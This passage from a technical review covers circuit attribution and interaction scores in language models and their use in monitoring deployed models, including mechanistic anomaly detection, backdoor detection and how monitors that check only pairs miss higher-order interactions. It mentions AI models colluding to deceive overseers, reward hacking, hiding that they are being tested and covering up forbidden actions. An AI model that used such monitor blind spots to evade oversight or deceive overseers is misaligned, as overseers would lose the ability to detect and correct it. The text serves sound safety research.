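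Pinning all eligible heads improved specificity on Qwen3 but lowered removal and faithfulness. On the other two models, it lowered all three. One likely reason for the lower scores is that the final tests pin nothing. A head whose loss the model can repair may look important during training with pinning, but ablating it in the tests does little. None of the default settings uses pinning.

### How a summary score can reverse a ranking

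Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka Attribution mainly on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers 12 combinations of model and task. The benchmark's main score is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from 0.1 to 100 percent of the components. Matryoshka Attribution averaged 5.6 on the secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the next-best method.

Circuits that matched the intact model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits typically favor the right answer far more strongly than the model does, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that oppose that answer. The score also gives half its weight to circuits with 50 to 100 percent of the components, and less than 1 percent to circuits with up to 1 percent of them. Arora and colleagues acknowledge both problems and calculate that even a random ranking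 gets about 0.25 from the largest circuits alone.

Suppose one ranking matches the model exactly, with a faithfulness of 1, at all ten circuit sizes in the benchmark. Another has a faithfulness of 0 at sizes up to 5 percent of the components, 2 at 10, 20 and 50 percent, and 1 at 100 percent. The area under the faithfulness curve is 1.00 for the first ranking and 1.60 for the second. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' summary, which caps faithfulness at 1 and spaces circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, gives 1.00 and 0.39.

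They report a real case of this on subject-verb agreement in Qwen3. One ranking recovered the behavior from the smallest circuits onward, while another recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1 percent of the components, and then overshot. The area was 0.94 for the early ranking and 1.01 for the late one, whereas their own summary score was 0.76 for the early ranking and 0.59 for the late one. The late ranking also did slightly better on MIB's other measure, the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, even though that measure penalizes overshooting.

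The same problem affects the comparison between the two learned rankings. On the public MIB test set, Matryoshka Attribution had the larger area, mostly because of overshooting. Its average distance from a faithfulness of 1 was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for a single untuned run of JuntaLearner. Each method tends to do best at what it was trained for: Matryoshka Attribution was better at preserving the behavior with small circuits, and JuntaLearner was better on removal and specificity. In the fifteen combinations above, Matryoshka Attribution had higher faithfulness than the JuntaLearner default in eight, but lower removal in twelve and lower specificity in thirteen.

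Arora and colleagues also introduced a measure called compactness, which reflects how often a circuit favors the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution scored higher than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly lower for others.

### No answer key

None of these measures compares a circuit with the correct one, because nobody has a complete circuit for these tasks in a trained model. Very different sets of components can also score equally well, as the two nearly separate sets of edges did on the indirect object task.

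The choice of method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. They used integrated gradients and relevance patching, a related method that passes credit backward through the layers. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared only 23 percent of their combined components, while circuits extracted with integrated gradients for two different tasks shared 56 percent.

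With integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. Li and Subramani attribute much of the overlap between circuits to MLP layers that many tasks share. In GPT-2 small, ablating the first MLP layer alone makes the model fail every task that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested. The main JuntaLearner experiments and the compressed-sensing study considered only attention heads, so their more specific results may not hold for circuits that include MLPs.

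Agreement between independent methods can partly substitute for a known circuit. Bair and colleagues found heads 16.21 and 15.13 by zeroing random subsets. Matryoshka Attribution, trained with activations from other prompts, also ranked these two heads highly on arithmetic. An earlier study of arithmetic had found that 16.21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and 15.13 to the second.

This is evidence that the two heads are important, but not that they interact in any particular way. Programs compiled with Tracr have known circuits, but mostly negligible interactions. Testing whether a method identifies interactions correctly would require models deliberately built with backup components.

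## Using interaction scores to oversee a model

In a 2023 post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris proposed using interaction scores to warn overseers that a deployed model is doing something new. Unlike disabling a circuit, this doesn't require knowing in advance which behavior to stop. Developers would attribute the model's output to its parts on data they have supervised thoroughly, then repeat the calculation in deployment. Small changes in how much credit individual parts get may be harmless. But if two parts interact in a way they never did on the supervised data, the model may be computing its answer differently.

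The post gives collusion as an example. If a model set out to deceive its overseers, the components that reason about the outcomes the overseers will check might begin to interact in a surprising way. The post gives no experimental evidence for this.

### Averaging over a distribution

An ordinary dividend compares each activation with one replacement. In the accompanying paper, *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023), MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris average over replacements from a whole reference distribution, which for a monitor would be the supervised data. For a score f that depends on two outputs x and y, the interaction is

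I(x, y) = f(x, y) − E[f(x, Y)] − E[f(X, y)] + 2E[f(X\*, Y\*)] − E[f(X, Y)]

where E is an average over the reference data. X and Y come from the same example, while X\* and Y\* come from two examples drawn independently. The score is then the sum of four terms:

- the average score, E[f(X, Y)]
- x's own score, E[f(x, Y)] − E[f(X\*, Y\*)]
- y's own score, E[f(X, y)] − E[f(X\*, Y\*)]
- the interaction, I(x, y)

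For f(x, y) = xy, the interaction simplifies to

I(x, y) = (x − mean of X)(y − mean of Y) − covariance of X and Y

Suppose both outputs are 1 on half of the supervised data and 3 on the other half. Both means are 2 and the average product is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the covariance is 5 − 2 × 2 = 1.

| x, y | In the supervised data? | Average score | x's own score | y's own score | Interaction | Actual score |
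|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Yes | 5 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 3 | Yes | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 3, 1 | No | 5 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 3 |

In the last row, only the interaction is new. Each part's own score also occurs on the supervised data, and the actual score of 3 is within the usual range.

A detector for unusual pairs of outputs would also flag this case. The interaction score is more selective because it excludes unusual pairs that make no difference to the result. If f were x + y, the interaction would be 0 for every pair. MacLeod and colleagues also prove that the interaction averages 0 over the reference data for any f, which makes 0 a natural baseline for a monitor.

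The own scores look ordinary only because they average over the other part. If we ablate x by replacing x = 3 with values from the supervised data, and keep y at its current value, the score falls by 3 on average when y is 3, but by only 1 when y is 1. On the supervised data, this effect is either 3 or −1, so an effect of 1 would also look unfamiliar. Ordinary single ablations can therefore reveal a new interaction, but not which other part is involved.

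Measuring the interactions directly takes far more runs. With 100 replacements per average, scoring all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small would take over a million runs for every new prompt. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that needs fewer runs: ablate a set of heads together and compare the damage with the sum of the separate damages. A difference proves an interaction, but they note that a match could also mean that several interactions cancel. This happens in the toy model, where the damage from ablating all three components together is 6 and the separate damages of 0, 0 and 6 also add up to 6. The check therefore misses the interaction between A and B, which are perfect substitutes.

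### Tests of anomaly detection

Researchers call the general approach mechanistic anomaly detection. It aims to flag outputs that come from an unusual internal process, even if nobody understands that process. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. Their detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like prompts among harder questions with names the detectors had not seen.

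Some detectors used activations, and others used estimates of how much ablating each attention head would change the answer. On Mistral, the best detector of each kind had an AUC of about 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama, the activation detector scored 0.76 and the ablation-based one 0.73. Results varied greatly between tasks, and no detector worked well on every model and task. Llama's detectors averaged about 0.9 or more on arithmetic, but 0.53 on judging sentiment, where the model had clearly learned the faulty rule.

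These experiments did not score pairs of heads. But the ablation estimates came from gradients taken with every other component at its current value, so a new interaction could have changed them, as it changes the effect of x in the example above. The modest results are therefore some evidence that the proposal would not help much, though they do not test it directly. The two families of detectors did pick up partly different information, as their scores had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.97 or more between some of the activation detectors. Simply combining the two sets of measurements brought no improvement.

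Johnston and colleagues also found that detection depends on how the test presents the anomaly. An earlier version of the data had only one name for each behavior. Adding more names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one. The detectors had probably been recognizing the name rather than the faulty reasoning.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) had more success in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* by assigning credit to trusted examples instead of components. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how well each altered model still predicts the original answer. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, the same changes should affect both. The method flags an input whose results correlate only weakly with those of the trusted examples.

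Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard 0-to-1 rating of defenses, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models, its AUC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested, including in models trained to disguise their activations. Their explanation is that a hidden mechanism must not harm normal performance, so it tends to depend on combinations of weights that the model barely uses on trusted examples. These results support the general idea of looking for behavior that normal mechanisms can't explain, but they provide no evidence about interactions between components.

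Work on locating faulty sensors also raises doubt about whether averaging over coalitions helps. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (2025) compares a sensor's Shapley value with a single term from its formula, the score of that sensor alone. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026) proves that the best tests based on either number have the same error rate when the sensors are independent. For two strongly correlated sensors, the Shapley test is better or worse depending on the sign of the correlation. Attention heads that read the same residual stream are unlikely to be independent, so we can't assume that averaging helps.

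### Flagging unfamiliar behavior

Linearity is the most useful of the usual axioms for a monitor. It ensures that the scores for an average over many prompts equal the average of the scores for each prompt, so an overseer can summarize the supervised data once and compare new prompts with the summary. However, an average can hide an interaction whose sign varies from input to input, as in the three-way XOR, so a monitor should store the full range of scores and not only their mean.

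A cap on the order can cause a monitor to miss a new behavior entirely. Suppose three heads each output 1 or −1, and the model's score is their product. On the supervised data, the product is always 1, and the four combinations that give this result are equally common:

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 1)

In deployment, the heads output (1, 1, −1), and the score is −1. Each value and each pair of values also occurs in the supervised data, and all the single and pair scores in the decomposition by MacLeod and colleagues are 0, as they are on that data. The triple's score of −2 accounts for the whole change from an average of 1 to a score of −1, so a monitor that checks only single and pair scores would detect nothing unusual.

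An index that satisfies efficiency would have to assign that −2 to single heads or pairs. This could trigger the alarm, but it would also falsely suggest that the heads interact in pairs. If the alarm leads to further investigation, that error is better than missing the change. A monitor can avoid both errors by adding the average to all the single and pair scores, then reporting the gap between this sum and the actual score. Here the gap is −2, so the monitor can detect that a higher-order interaction has changed without searching all the triples.

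### Deciding what to remove

Symmetry helps when someone wants to stop a behavior. It guarantees that two interchangeable heads get the same score, so a backup appears on the list next to the head it can replace.

Because of the same guarantee, the Shapley values don't show which of the two is active in the intact model. *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that the Shapley value's equal division treats synergy and redundancy alike. The name movers and their backups get nearly equal values, so an overseer who disabled only the group with the slightly higher value would leave most of the behavior in place.

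Pair scores show that two heads depend on each other but not how. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) criticizes interaction indices in general for this, since a negative score can mean either that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off.

| Relation | Neither intact | Only A intact | Only B intact | Both intact | Pair dividend | Shapley values |
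|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are substitutes | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 | A 3, B 3 |
| B switches A off | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | A 3, B −3 |

If A and B are substitutes, the overseer has to remove both to stop the behavior. If B switches A off, the intact model doesn't show the behavior, and removing B would make it appear. The Shapley values differ between the two cases here, but the safest course is still to ablate the proposed set and measure the result, which takes one run per test prompt.

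### Judging whether an explanation is complete

Efficiency is less useful for this purpose than it seems, because it guarantees that the listed scores add up to the model's full score however much the index leaves out. For example, if a model scores 6 when three particular heads are all intact and 0 otherwise, the order-two Shapley-Taylor index gives each of the three pairs a score of 2. These add up to 6, although no pair contributes to the score without the third head. Someone who took the list literally would expect the model to score 2 after one head was ablated, when it would actually score 0.

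A matching total is therefore no evidence that an explanation is complete. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, which treats leaving out an interaction as assuming that it is zero, or at least small enough for the remaining terms to approximate the model well. We can test this assumption by predicting the scores of ablations that were not used to build the explanation, and the list of pairs fails the first such test.

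Even a perfect result covers only the prompts, players and replacement values in the test.

### The impossibility theorems

Some uses of attribution scores fail for a more basic reason. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether such scores can reveal how a model responds to a change in one of its inputs. A rejected loan applicant, for instance, may want to know whether a higher credit score would help. Their theorems cover every method that has two properties:

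- **Completeness:** This is the efficiency axiom, with the model's average output on a baseline distribution as the starting point.
- **Linearity:** If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any such method, no test based only on a feature's attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing at distinguishing two kinds of local behavior, such as rising and falling.

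For example, suppose a model has one feature, with a current value of 0 and a baseline value of 2. By completeness, the attribution is f(0) − f(2). Between −1 and 1, one such model has f(x) = x and another has f(x) = −x, and both then fall to −5 at x = 2. The attribution is 5 for both, but raising the feature slightly from 0 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, since a model may ignore all but one.

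The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behavior with a simple function elsewhere, which is true of ordinary neural networks. If we knew that the model was linear, the attribution would give the right answer.

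The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for trained networks. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the tests. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

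People do use these scores to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. In fairness to the mathematics, the methods were arguably never meant for this use. They explain how a model's output differs from its output at a baseline, rather than how it responds to small changes in the input.

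The theorems do not apply directly to ablation, because a component that is either intact or ablated does not vary continuously. But a similar problem remains, because two models with the same Shapley values can respond differently to the same ablation, as the toy model and its additive counterpart do.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of a single feature, and one wants to know whether changing that feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. Under their bound, five random queries detect such an effect with a probability of at least 92 percent and never raise a false alarm. For ten features at once, the same guarantee takes roughly 20,000 queries. Ablating the exact set of heads one plans to disable follows the same advice and takes much less computation,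 because there is only one change to test.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features carry overlapping information. Equally accurate models can then rely on different features, so a ranking that stays the same across models must be wrong about some of them or leave some features unranked. When two heads do the same job, reporting a tie may therefore be more accurate than ranking one above the other. Switching to another method with the same axioms may not help, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods that satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

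### Monitoring in practice

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists real-time monitoring for unsafe reasoning inside models as an unsolved problem. Developers now use several internal monitoring and auditing tools, but the main ones do not calculate interaction scores.

Some tools read the model's activations directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers trained on activations, that detect when a model is seeking reward without doing its task as intended. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and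 found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

These tools show what information an activation contains, but not which components jointly produced it or whether others would compensate if those components were disabled. They are much better suited to constant use, however, because a probe needs only the activations from a run the model is already making, while an interaction score requires extra runs for every prompt.

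Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now favors research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Tools that translate activations into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

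Interaction scores are better suited to the investigations that follow an alarm. Lindsey describes a growing need to find the root causes of incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator can run the model thousands of times on one prompt, and measuring every coalition of ten suspected components takes only 1,024 runs. The investigator would still need another method to choose those ten components.
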